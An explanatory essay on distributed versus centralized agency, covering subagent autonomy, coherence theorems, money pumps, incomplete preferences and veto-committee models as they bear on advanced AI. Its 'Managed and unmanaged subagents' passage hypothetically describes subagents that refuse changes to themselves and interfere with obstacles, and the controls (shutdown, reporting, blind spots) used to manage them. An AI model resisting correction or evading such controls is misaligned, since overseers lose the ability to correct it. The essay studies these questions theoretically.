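# Distributed and centralized agency: how the autonomy of subagents trades efficiency against robustness

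## Agents made of subagents

In decision theory and AI research, "agent" commonly means anything whose behavior an observer can usefully predict by assuming that it has goals and beliefs and acts on them. People are the standard example, but companies, states and some computer programs also qualify. Many agents have parts that are agents themselves, such as a company's departments and the staff within them. Centralized and distributed agency differ in how much independence these parts keep.

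Subagents are parts of a larger agent that an observer can usefully describe as having goals and beliefs of their own. Their autonomy is how far they can act, refuse or object based on those goals and beliefs without permission from a center. For example, two furniture makers might have ten workshops each. One is a firm whose managers at headquarters choose the designs, buy the timber and tell every workshop what to build each month, so its workshops have very little autonomy. The other is a federation whose workshops share a brand and a delivery service. Its workshops have a lot of autonomy, because each has its own customers, forms its own opinion about what will sell, and can turn down a joint order that it thinks foolish.

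The firm's managers might list the possible results of each plan, give each result a number for how good it is, multiply each number by the probability of that result, and add up the products. The rule that assigns the numbers is a utility function, and an agent that always picks the plan with the highest total is an expected utility maximizer. Suppose all ten workshops could build the same chair, with a 90% chance of earning 100 and a 10% chance of losing 200. The total is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. Letting each workshop build what it likes reliably earns 60. So the firm builds the one chair, and on average it earns more from the same wood and labor. An agent is efficient in this sense when it gets as much of what it wants as its resources allow, in situations it has foreseen.

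The flop was on the managers' list, so their sum already allows for it. A glue that gives way after one cold winter was not. In the firm, the bad glue is in every chair. In the federation, perhaps three workshops bought it and a fourth sent it back because the foreman disliked the smell. Robustness is continuing to perform well after errors, attacks or situations nobody foresaw, and here the federation has more of it. (The example is a little unfair to the firm. Ten independent workshops could all fall for the same glue salesman.)

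### Ngo's contrast

The contrast in these terms comes from Richard Ngo, who had posted slides from a talk on the subject, with a short introduction, by March 2026. MATS, an AI safety research fellowship program, lists him as an independent researcher who previously worked on alignment at DeepMind and governance at OpenAI. He distinguishes centralized from distributed agents by how autonomous their subagents are, and says that centralized agents are more efficient and distributed agents more robust. He identifies centralized agents with those that the theory of expected utility maximization describes. He would eventually like to understand how an agent could be both efficient and robust, which is roughly what he means by "coalitional".

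He describes distributed and centralized agents by how much autonomy their subagents have and by how they trade efficiency against robustness. The amount of autonomy can serve as a definition, since anyone can check whether a workshop is free to refuse an order. The trade-off is a claim about how each kind of agent performs, and it could be false. If robustness were part of what "distributed" meant, a federation that collapsed in its first bad winter would not count as distributed, and no evidence could count against the claim that distributed agents are more robust.

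Ngo acknowledges that robustness is hard to formalize, because it means performing well in situations that nobody predicted, some of which nobody could have predicted. To calculate how well the firm copes with bad glue, for example, a mathematician has to put bad glue into the model and give it a probability. If the managers have the same model, they can include bad glue in their own calculations, and maximizing expected utility deals with it as well as anything can. The mathematician could instead give the managers an incomplete list of possible problems and study how they fare, but then the result depends on which omissions the mathematician happened to think of. Ngo calls his characterizations of distributed agents tentative and says that a formal definition still needs a lot of work.

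### The search for a scale-free theory

Ngo traces the idea that a mind is made of many smaller agents to *Society of Mind* (1986), by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. More recent work tries to express the idea mathematically, and much of it comes from Jan Kulveit. The AXRP podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) introduces him as the co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which studies systems that contain both humans and AIs.

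*Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit 2024), written as a conversation with the language model Claude, argued that AI safety needed a good formalism for agents inside agents and that, as far as Kulveit knew, none existed. His main requirement is that a theory use the same type of object at every level. Voting theory doesn't meet this requirement, because the voters are agents but the outcome is a result or a contract, which has no goals and could not vote in a larger election. The objects must also represent goals and beliefs. Kulveit finds that Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames come close but are better suited to actions. The theory must also be able to describe conflict between levels, such as a corporation that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a whole that gains agency while its parts lose it. He compares the present state of the subject to the understanding of conflict before game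 theory, when generals and gamblers each knew a good deal but nobody had noticed that the same mathematics applied to both.

Ngo took up the same aim in March 2025 under the name "scale-free theory of intelligent agency". A theory is scale-free if it stays true when one zooms in or out. Such a theory would use one set of concepts to describe a carpenter torn about working late, two workshops in dispute over a customer, and the whole federation's rivalry with the firm.

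By this standard, Ngo found fault with both leading candidates. Expected utility maximization treats goals and beliefs as separate, although real agents build both out of the same concepts and revise both when the concepts change. It also has trouble with agents that act on rules of thumb learned by trial and error, long before they understand why the rules work. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, better captures the link between goals and beliefs. In it, a brain constantly predicts its own inputs, and a goal is a prediction so rigid that changing the world is easier than changing the prediction. But the theory treats one level of agency as special, because the parts of an agent cooperate with each other and strategic conflict happens only between agents. Ngo proposed that subagents compete and cooperate at every level and contain subagents of their own. He described the work supporting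 this idea as vague and tentative.

Ngo is betting that a scale-free theory exists because he sees so many similarities between minds, companies and countries. *Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of working notes on agents that arise from smaller ones, contains a conjecture that points the other way. In a collective of more than about a thousand people, members can't communicate enough to establish complicated shared values, so they coordinate on the simplest purpose available, which is to keep the collective going. A small family firm can hold on to richer values. The evidence for this conjecture is thin (communist states that turned nationalist, safety-minded AI labs that turned to building more capable systems). But if something like it is right, an agent's size affects what kind of goals it can have, and a theory that holds at all scales would have to explain that.

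### Who decides, and whose goals count

In everyday use, "centralized" conflates three questions: who makes the decisions, whose goals the decisions serve, and why the parts can rely on each other. The furniture firm is centralized in all three respects. Headquarters makes the decisions, the decisions serve the owners' goals, and the workshops comply because headquarters can replace their managers.

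Wei Dai, known for his work on decision theory, asked Ngo to consider many fully autonomous agents with exactly the same values and no hierarchy among them. Dai thinks this is a likely outcome for advanced AI, because agents with the same values have no reason to lie to one another. Such a group could form through a bargain in which everyone adopts a compromise set of values, or because copies of one agent coordinate better and outcompete everyone else. He guessed that Ngo would call the group centralized, and objected that this would put it in the same category as people who defer to an authority, who are almost exactly the reverse because they have a hierarchy and no shared values.

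Dai uses "same values" to mean having the same utility function over whole histories of the world and the same prior probabilities. Two robots with identical code that each want to hold the only available coin do not share values in this sense, because they differ on which robot should end up with it.

A fully centralized agent has parts that serve one set of goals through one decision process. Dai's group has a single set of goals, but its decision-making is as distributed as a group's can be. Ngo's answer focused on trust, since agents with identical values may not know that their values are identical and may therefore prefer to keep resources rather than hand them over. He would call the group centralized if it resolved this deadlock by appointing a leader, and distributed if its members resolved it through values about how to treat each other, such as honesty.

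The essay *distributed decisions* describes a milder version of Dai's case, in which a group of friends each hold different information. The group has no central store of beliefs to update, but the friends still steer the world toward a narrow set of outcomes. The essay concludes that the group is still well modeled as one "distributed Bayesian agent" that maximizes expected utility. This complicates Ngo's picture, because expected utility maximization describes what a system pursues and how consistently, and a system can fit that description without central control. An argument that advanced agents will end up with a single utility function therefore does not yet show that they will have a single decision-maker.

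### What makes a part a subagent

This assumes that one can tell a subagent from a mere part. Kulveit relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. When this works at two levels at once, as with a corporation and its employees, Kulveit calls the whole a superagent and the agents within it subagents. A crowd in a shopping mall contains agents but is probably not an agent itself. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory account of what distinguishes the two cases.

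One reader of Kulveit's dialogue made the problem concrete with a toy model that its inventor calls "extremely simplistic". Two people each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin. A choice counts as intentional if some combination of goal and belief would make it the single best choice. Suppose both people flip. Each person's choice can be intentional when considered alone. For example, the first person might want the two results to match but believe that the second will mismatch any definite call, so that flipping gives a 50% chance of a match and calling gives none. But the pair's joint choice is not intentional. The pair could have produced any of the four possible results for certain, while flipping gives each a one-in-four chance. The expected score from flipping is therefore the average of the four results' scores, which is never higher than the highest of them, so no goal makes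 flipping the pair's single best option. If both had called heads, the joint choice could have been intentional, since the pair's goal might be to get two heads. In this model, both people are agents either way, but whether they together form a third agent depends on what they do.

Cole Wyeth objected to Ngo's view, as he understood it from Ngo's remarks at a conference on agent foundations. If every agent consists of cooperating subagents, then so does every subagent, and the decomposition never ends. Without a stopping point, the definition is also too broad, since any material consists of molecules that "cooperate" in some sense. Wyeth also gave two examples of agents that plainly have no subagents. One is a basic chess engine, which searches the tree of possible moves for the one with the best guaranteed result and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote. The other is MC-AIXI-CTW,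 a program that approximates AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that plans by considering all computable hypotheses about its environment. The program stores its beliefs separately from its reward signal and can learn a variety of games from scratch.

Ngo replied that the decomposition ends in agents whose domains are so simple that they rarely need new concepts, such as one that recognizes shapes or one that picks up a cup. The cup agent looks about a second ahead, and Ngo is willing to call it a utility maximizer with a bounded scope. It scores 1 for a cup in the hand, 0 for no cup and −10 for a cup knocked over. If it has an 85% chance of a clean grip and a 10% chance of a spill, reaching has an expected score of 0.85 − 1 = −0.15, so it does better to hold still and score 0.

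This stops the regress, but it narrows the claim that all agents have subagents to agents that must keep forming new concepts. The chess engine, with its fixed board and rules, is not one of these. Wyeth's counterexamples therefore refute the universal claim but not the narrower one, though MC-AIXI-CTW is close to the kind of agent the narrower claim covers. The cup agent also fits badly with another test, which *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes to Ngo from a private exchange. On that test, a part counts as a subagent only if it has situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. The cup agent hardly does that, because it looks only one second ahead.

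It seems better to treat being a subagent as a matter of degree. Ngo leans this way in a 2025 sketch, which defines a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals. A strict standard of consistency yields tiny subagents, perhaps concerned with a single object, while a loose one yields subagents as large as an ideology. In the same notes, Ngo interprets the biologist Michael Levin as holding that a system with some agency consists of parts with slightly less, and that this continues down through smaller parts with no sharp line at any level.

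Wyeth adds that the coalitional picture is useful for prediction only if the subagents are big enough to negotiate and have distinct objectives whose compromise determines what the whole does. He mentions the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small specialized organisms that casual observers mistake for a jellyfish. Its members are alive and separate, but they work together so tightly that one can predict what the colony will do without considering them.

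### Managed and unmanaged subagents

A man o' war's members and a federation's workshops are both parts of something larger, but they differ in autonomy. One proposal grew out of a debate with Ngo about instrumental goals (things wanted for the sake of something else) and terminal goals (things wanted for themselves). It replaces that pair with a spectrum of autonomy, from closely managed subagents to unmanaged ones.

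In the proposal's example, an agent wants caffeine, decides on coffee, and starts a subagent to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the agent settles for tea. If the coffee subagent is unmanaged, it will keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop and may interfere with whatever stands in its way, because agents steer toward their goals. The parent therefore has reason to manage it. The parent can limit the subagent's domain, require reports, keep a way to shut it down, give it blind spots that prevent it from considering some options, and threaten to punish disobedience. An unmanaged subagent can think about anything, refuse changes to itself, and hold out under pressure. The proposal predicts that most real subagents will be close to either fully managed or fully unmanaged.

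In this account, closely managed subagents seem weaker in many ways. The suggested reason is that blocking a small region of thought usually means blocking a much larger one around it. For example, a workshop ordered never to question suppliers also won't report bad glue. The alternative is to choose subagents that already value honesty and cooperation and then leave them alone. The evidence is personal observation rather than measurement, so the account is best taken as a hypothesis about why centralization has drawbacks.

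An agent with a single utility function would need none of these controls over the coffee errand. It would value coffee only as a source of caffeine, so once tea was on its way, the errand would be worth nothing and the agent would drop it. This is a large part of the appeal of centralized designs, and a family of results known as coherence theorems appears to show that such designs are required.

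## Why coherence theorems favor a single utility function

An agent is coherent if its choices are consistent with maximizing one utility function. The usual argument that advanced agents will be coherent starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The furniture firm's plan to build the same chair everywhere is a lottery, because the chair may sell or flop.

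### The four axioms

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences fit the maximization of expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness. Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or counts the two as exactly equal. If the firm's managers can take an order for tables or an order for beds, this axiom rules out the answer "we can't compare them".
- Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Managers who rank tables above beds and beds above stools must rank tables above stools.
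- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of a third thing. Managers who prefer tables to beds must prefer a coin flip between tables and stools to a coin flip between beds and stools.
- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse. Let Z be a fire that destroys a workshop. Managers who prefer tables to beds must accept some tiny risk of fire to get the tables, so no outcome can be infinitely bad.

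The axioms produce a utility function roughly as follows. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any other outcome is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that the agent values exactly as much. If the managers are indifferent between an ordinary year and a gamble with a 70% chance of their best year and a 30% chance of the fire, an ordinary year has a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace every outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble, which reduces the lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. An even chance of an ordinary year or the best year comes to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. This number is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

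An agent that breaks an axiom does not maximize expected utility, but the theorem does not show that such an agent wastes anything, so it might still do perfectly well.

### Money pumps

Money pumps supply the missing penalty. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste a one-lump difference in sugar. When two cups differ by one lump, she prefers the one with less sugar, to keep her intake down. But she can taste a difference of two lumps and has a sweet tooth, so she prefers three lumps to one. Her preferences therefore form a cycle in which she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

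Suppose she has the cup with three lumps. A waiter offers to swap it for the cup with two lumps for a penny, and she accepts. He then offers the cup with one lump for another penny, and finally the cup with three lumps for a third penny. She accepts each time because the swap is worth more than a penny to her. She now holds the cup she started with and is three pennies poorer, and the waiter can repeat the same offers.

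She can escape this version if she knows the offers in advance. She can foresee that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her with her old cup and three pennies fewer. She therefore stops after the first trade, with two lumps for a penny, and has lost nothing by her own preferences.

Gustafsson closes the escape by changing the order of the offers. The waiter first offers to go away for a penny, leaving her with her three lumps. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her cup for a cup with one lump, and if she refuses that too, for a cup with two. She reasons backward. At the last offer, she would choose two lumps over three. At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between one lump and two, and she would choose one. So refusing to pay leads to one lump, and because she prefers three lumps to one even after losing a penny, she pays to keep the cup she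 already had.

### From lost pennies to a single set of goals

Paying the waiter is a dominated strategy, meaning that some alternative is never worse and sometimes better by the agent's own preferences. She could have refused every offer and kept both the cup and the penny. The argument about AI generalizes from cases like this. An agent that does not maximize a single utility function is supposedly liable to follow dominated strategies, and so to waste money, time or energy. If it keeps doing so, rivals that waste less will replace it. If it is clever enough, it will notice the waste and change itself to prevent it. Either way, the advanced agents that remain will be expected utility maximizers. Steve Omohundro seems to have been the first to make this argument about AI, in a 2007 paper on self-improving systems.

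A group of subagents can look wasteful in the same way, even if each subagent is sensible. Suppose three workshops in the federation vote on which timber to stock. The first ranks oak over pine over ash, the second pine over ash over oak, and the third ash over oak over pine. By two votes to one, the federation prefers oak to pine, pine to ash, and ash to oak. A timber merchant can then exploit the federation as the waiter exploited the coffee drinker, although no single workshop would fall for it. The Marquis de Condorcet is usually credited with discovering such voting cycles in the 18th century. The federation also wastes money, more simply, when one workshop pays to ship a load of oak north and another pays to ship it back.

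The coherence argument directly supports only a single set of goals, which Wei Dai's like-minded agents have without any headquarters. It seems to favor centralized designs because the firm avoids both problems by having its headquarters apply one ranking to everything.

### Which outcomes count

Those shipments of oak are a waste if the federation cares only about timber and money, since it has paid twice for nothing. If it also cares about letting each workshop run its own yard, they may have been worth the money.

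Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a general form of this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Any behavior maximizes some utility function, because whatever an agent does, it maximizes the function that gives 1 to its exact entire history and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise says that coherence is consistent with any behavior. Since some behavior has no goal, coherence alone cannot show that an agent has one.

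Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates Shah's argument with a creature that only twitches. It looks aimless, but it may care about delicate patterns in its own history. Similarly, a traveler who flies out and home again ends up where she started with less money, but, as AI Impacts observes, she would not worry if the airline claimed to have money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. The coffee drinker may have a similar reason, such as liking to be waited on.

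Gustafsson notes that if agents may distinguish outcomes as finely as they please, any sequence of choices can count as rational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if a rational agent is allowed to care about the difference. This preserves the money-pump argument, but it requires a judgment about what it is reasonable to care about, which the four axioms don't supply. Because that judgment is about rational agents, it doesn't guarantee what an actual AI system will care about.

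Coherence constrains behavior once someone specifies which outcomes count. For example, if an agent wants things it can get with resources and doesn't care how it uses the resources, then wasting them is a loss. People disagree about how often that condition will hold. Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments still imply some push toward goal-directed behavior.

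A more recent commenter on Shah's essay draws the missing premise from how people train AI. An agent that wanted to avoid all planning and act at random could do so very competently without ever seeking resources or power. So we need a separate reason to think the agent cares about outcomes. The commenter's reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of a model's work and rewards success. This seems like the right kind of argument, because it rests on facts about AI systems. But it is no longer a coherence argument, and rewarding good results doesn't determine how many subagents produce them.

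### What the cited theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that the inference from coherence theorems to a single utility function fails at its first step, even if everyone agrees on which outcomes count. AI safety researchers often wrote as if theorems proved that agents that don't maximize expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Thornley checked the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this.

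Dominated strategies don't appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links four axioms to a utility function. They also don't appear in Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them, or in the related Bolker–Jeffrey theorem. Cox's theorem concerns only degrees of belief.

Dutch book arguments concern sure losses. A person who thinks rain is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely might pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and the other worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has then spent $1.20 to win exactly $1. But this shows only that her beliefs should obey the laws of probability, and places no constraint on her preferences.

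The complete class theorem comes closest. Under its assumptions, a policy (a rule for choosing actions in response to observations) is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to every possible circumstance. But those assumptions include complete and transitive preferences, so the theorem can't show that an agent that violates either axiom will waste anything.

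Some readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so narrowly that nothing could qualify. One of them proved a small theorem in the comments: if an agent has a price, positive or negative, for moving from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of trades can extract money from it, then it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, which isn't enough to establish a utility function. And an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences, as the reader acknowledged. Another commenter preferred a looser definition that would include any result connecting not harming oneself to some kind of consistency. Thornley replied that the results that qualify under this definition still don't support the argument's conclusion. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, and both sides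 accept that completeness needs a separate assumption or argument.

*Let's look for coherence theorems* gives a counterexample to a more precise conjecture, that any strategy which maximizes no expected utility is dominated. A whole number is hidden, and a player can either pass or name a number and bet that it isn't the hidden one. Passing isn't dominated, because any number she names could be the hidden one. Yet no probabilities and utilities make passing the best choice. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so among infinitely many numbers, some must be extremely unlikely. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, she can name a number with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being the hidden one, and the bet is worth taking.

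This refutes the conjecture as stated, though the example depends on an unlimited supply of numbers. With only ten numbers, all equally likely, a player who thinks a loss is 20 times as bad as a win is good has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 from betting, so she maximizes expected utility by passing. One commenter also complained that someone who refuses every bet she could lose is passing up free money, whether or not her strategy meets the definition of dominated. The missing axiom of completeness is a more serious problem for the inference, because its absence can matter with only three options.

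### An agent that leaves a pair unranked

Thornley gives the example of someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. She might be indifferent, so that adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, just as it would if she were choosing between two identical piles of cash. Or she might have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make her prefer it and taking a dollar away wouldn't make her prefer the album. Completeness rules out preferential gaps but allows indifference.

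A-minus is A, the egg, with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A-minus but ranks neither against B. It starts with A. A dealer offers B for A, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer A to B. The dealer then offers A-minus for B, and the agent accepts because it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. Neither trade went against its preferences, but it has ended up with A-minus when it could have kept A by refusing to trade.

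Unlike the coffee drinker, this agent can avoid the loss without acting against any of its preferences, because it doesn't prefer accepting either offer to refusing it. To ensure the agent avoids the loss, Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After trading A for B, the agent may keep B but may not take A-minus.

Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to choose something it likes less than an available alternative, provided the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backward from them, and has transitive strict preferences. Such an agent gives up A for a later choice between two options only if at least one of them is no worse than A. Suppose the rule forbids the first option because it is worse than A. The second must then be no worse than A. The agent can't like the second less than the first, because transitivity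 would then make the second worse than A too.

The drawback of the rule is that it makes choices depend on history. Two agents with the same preferences might each hold B and be able to swap it for A-minus. The one that has always had B may trade, but the one that gave up A to get B must refuse. An agent that ranked only final outcomes by a single number would have no reason to consider how it got B.

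That has a practical drawback, because the agent must remember everything it has turned down. One commenter asked whether it could put that memory to better use. Another suggested that an agent that has refused enough options will eventually appear to an observer to have complete preferences. Thornley took this worry seriously, but thought it matters whether an agent must fill every gap in its preferences at the start or only as it encounters them.

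The rule can also close off opportunities. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* describes a woman who turns down her first suitor, then refuses all the later ones because they are slightly worse. She ends up single, but if she doesn't rank being single against marriage, she has not followed a dominated strategy.

Thornley assumes that the agent knows its future trades, but in an exchange about transitivity he wrote that he had become less convinced that this assumption is reasonable for predicting advanced AI. Without it, he thought, money pumps may give some reason to expect transitive preferences after all.

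### Can an exploiter fill in the gap?

In the comments, a user who is apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to spread coherence arguments, replies to Thornley by offering to complete the agent's preferences for it. Whenever the agent can't compare two goods, the exploiter will swap them in whichever direction helps finish a money pump. On this argument, the agent should not object, because it has no preference either way.

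Thornley answers that the agent can refuse the trade, because having no preference between B and A-minus leaves it free to accept or refuse. Under the rule, it refuses whenever accepting would complete a series of trades that leaves it worse off.

The critic wasn't satisfied and asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future and is incoherent, yet avoids dominated strategies. A rock also avoids them, he pointed out, but only because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock can be described as indifferent between all options, which would make its preferences complete. For his own example, he asked the critic to imagine an arbitrarily powerful agent with A, A-minus and B among its options and the gaps already described.

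Thornley seems right that, as a matter of logic, a gap does not by itself force an agent to lose anything. But even if an agent with gaps could exist, people may never build one. Another commenter suggested that people who try to make the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it precisely, will probably get something very close to an expected utility maximizer. Thornley thought that could well be right. He was disputing the further claim that money pumps would later turn a powerful agent with gaps into a maximizer.

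Gustafsson defends completeness with a more elaborate pump. He agrees that the simple trade from A to B to A-minus doesn't force a loss, so he adds a principle of precaution: don't give up an option for a later choice that might leave you with something worse and can't leave you with anything you prefer. He then builds four offers on it. The agent starts with the egg, A, and can keep it by refusing all four. The dealer offers, in order:

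1. to go away for a dollar, leaving the agent with A-minus;
2. to go away for two dollars;
3. to swap the egg for the album, B;
4. to swap the egg for the album with a dollar taken away, B-minus.

The agent reasons backward from the fourth offer, where it has a gap between A and B-minus and might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks getting B-minus when it could have had B, with no prospect of anything it prefers to B. By precaution, it would take B. The second offer is then a choice between the egg with two dollars lost and the album. The agent has a gap here too and might choose either, so refusing the first offer risks losing two dollars instead of one, again with no prospect of anything it prefers. By precaution, the agent pays the dollar at once, although it could have kept the egg for free.

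Thornley's rule also stops this money pump. An agent that turned down B at the third offer would never accept B-minus at the fourth, and one that refused to pay one dollar would never pay two. Refusing the first offer is therefore no longer risky, so the agent doesn't need to pay as a precaution.

The two philosophers therefore disagree about whether the past may affect which choice is rational now. Gustafsson assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Once the agent has given up the egg, the egg is a sunk cost, and Gustafsson sees no reason for it to affect a choice between the album and something else. This is plausible for many decisions, but an agent that expects to meet dealers has a practical reason to adopt Thornley's rule in advance, and it loses no money if it sticks to the rule.

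Gustafsson's conclusion is also about rationality. He holds that an agent's rationality can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force a loss in some possible situation are irrational even if that situation never arises. He therefore considers it irrelevant how likely the agent is to meet a money pump, but that likelihood matters a great deal for a prediction about AI, because competition can replace an agent only for losses it actually suffers. An agent that rarely meets someone making the four well-chosen offers needed to exploit it may keep the gaps in its preferences for a long time.

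Completeness is important because Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume it. It is also the axiom that distributed agents are most likely to violate. A commenter on Thornley's essay described an agent that prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of at least one. The agent doesn't rank a basket of five apples and two bananas against a basket of two apples and five bananas. Two subagents, one wanting apples and the other bananas, would produce the same pattern if each could veto any trade that made it worse off.

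## Committees with vetoes, and contracts that merge them

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, turned vetoes like these into a general model of incomplete preferences in *Why Subagents?* (2019). His example is an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to plain cheese, and both toppings to either one alone. Between pepperoni and mushrooms, it keeps whichever it already has, which is a preferential gap rather than indifference. The agent's preferences never form a loop, so nobody can lead it around a cycle of paid trades.

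We could still give this agent a single utility function that rises with every trade it accepts, with 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushrooms and 3 for both. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushrooms works just as well, but either version implies a preference between them that the agent doesn't have. Wentworth instead proposes a committee that behaves exactly as the agent does, much like the two subagents with the fruit. One member cares only about pepperoni, the other only about mushrooms, and each has a veto.

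He points out that for any preferences without cycles, there is a committee of this kind that reproduces them. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences. The name comes from geometry. If each member's utility is an axis, the committee prefers one pizza to another when the first is at least as high along every axis. The two-topping agent has order dimension 2.

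Adding olives as a third topping raises the number of members needed to 3. The agent won't swap mushrooms with olives for pepperoni alone, or the reverse, so one member must prefer the first and another the second. The member who prefers pepperoni alone can't also be the one who prefers mushrooms alone to pepperoni with olives. She would then rank pepperoni above mushrooms with olives, mushrooms with olives at least as high as mushrooms, mushrooms above pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni with olives at least as high as pepperoni, which is a cycle. Each topping therefore needs its own defender. A finite committee is always enough for a finite number of options, but infinitely many options may require infinitely many members.

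The model can be used to identify a committee that would behave like the agent, but this doesn't mean the agent contains one. For example, someone might fail to rank two pizzas because she has never tasted either.

### Markets without a utility function

Wentworth expects gaps mainly because of path dependence, where an agent's preferences depend on how it reached its present situation. Suppose a traveler prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Wentworth handles this by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. The traveler can't move directly between the two states, so she never has to choose between them, and the model must have a gap there.

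Financial markets have the same structure. Reliably extracting money from them is very hard, so the coherence argument seemed to imply that a market maximizes some utility function. Wentworth looked for this function and found that economists had already shown, in a result called the nonexistence of a representative agent, that a market need not have one. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he imagines a market whose traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares and later hold 150 of each. Depending on the trades in between, they might then exchange the shares one for one, or give two Apple shares for one Google share.

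A simple numerical example needs only two traders. Ann always keeps three-quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, while Bob keeps one-quarter of his in Apple and the rest in Google. Together they hold 150 shares of each company. If they are equally rich, half of their combined wealth is in Apple, and the exchange rate is one to one. If Bob has five-sixths of the wealth, Apple's portion is 1/6 × 3/4 + 5/6 × 1/4 = 1/3, and a Google share is worth two Apple shares. An outsider who sees only the total holdings can't tell which rate to expect, because the distribution of wealth is a hidden state. Ann and Bob will never both agree to change that distribution without getting something in return.

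### Vetoes over gambles

*Why Subagents?* leaves uncertainty as an open problem and conjectures that a committee of expected utility maximizers would still be enough. For lotteries with known probabilities, economists had proved something very close to this. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, keep transitivity, independence and a slightly strengthened form of continuity, and drop completeness. They prove that such preferences always correspond to a set U of utility functions, where for any lotteries p and q:

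p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of lottery p according to the function u. The theorem holds when the number of possible prizes is finite, or when the prizes are sums of money between two fixed limits. (The general condition is that the prizes form a compact metric space.)

Suppose each member of the pizza committee gets 1 if her topping is on the pizza and 0 otherwise. A coin flip between pepperoni and mushrooms is worth 0.5 to each of them. A 60% chance of both toppings, with plain cheese otherwise, is worth 0.6 to each, so they swap the coin flip for it. But they won't swap a guaranteed pepperoni pizza for the 60% chance, because the pepperoni member would drop from 1 to 0.6.

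Dubra and colleagues mention coalitions as one reason to study such preferences, since a coalition's members may each have their own utility function. They also show how far the preferences determine the set of utility functions. Adding a member whose utility is a weighted sum of the existing members' utilities, with no negative weights, changes nothing, because she never objects unless someone else does. So even complete knowledge of an agent's preferences isn't enough to determine how many subagents it has. There is also always a single utility function that agrees with all of the committee's strict preferences. An agent could maximize that function without ever going against a unanimous wish, but nobody could tell from the function which pairs of options the committee had been unable to rank.

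Committee members may also disagree about probabilities. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) covers this more general case by representing incomplete preferences with sets of probabilities as well as utilities.

### When a group is a money pump

A committee with vetoes makes one joint choice at a time, but subagents often act separately, and each one's payoff depends on what the others do. In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) ask when such a group can avoid being a money pump. Two furniture workshops can illustrate their simplest example. The first can make tables or beds, and the second can make chairs or mattresses. Each cell gives the first workshop's profit, then the second's.

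| | Chairs | Mattresses |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Beds | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

The first workshop always earns one more from tables than from beds. The second earns more from mattresses only if the first makes beds, so if it makes mattresses, it is betting that the first will choose the less profitable product.

An outside observer can profit from this by offering bets. A workshop that chooses mattresses over chairs presumably expects mattresses to be at least as profitable, so it should accept a bet in which it receives the profit from mattresses and pays the profit that chairs would have brought. The observer makes this bet with the second workshop if it chooses mattresses, and makes the corresponding bet at double stakes with the first workshop if it chooses beds.

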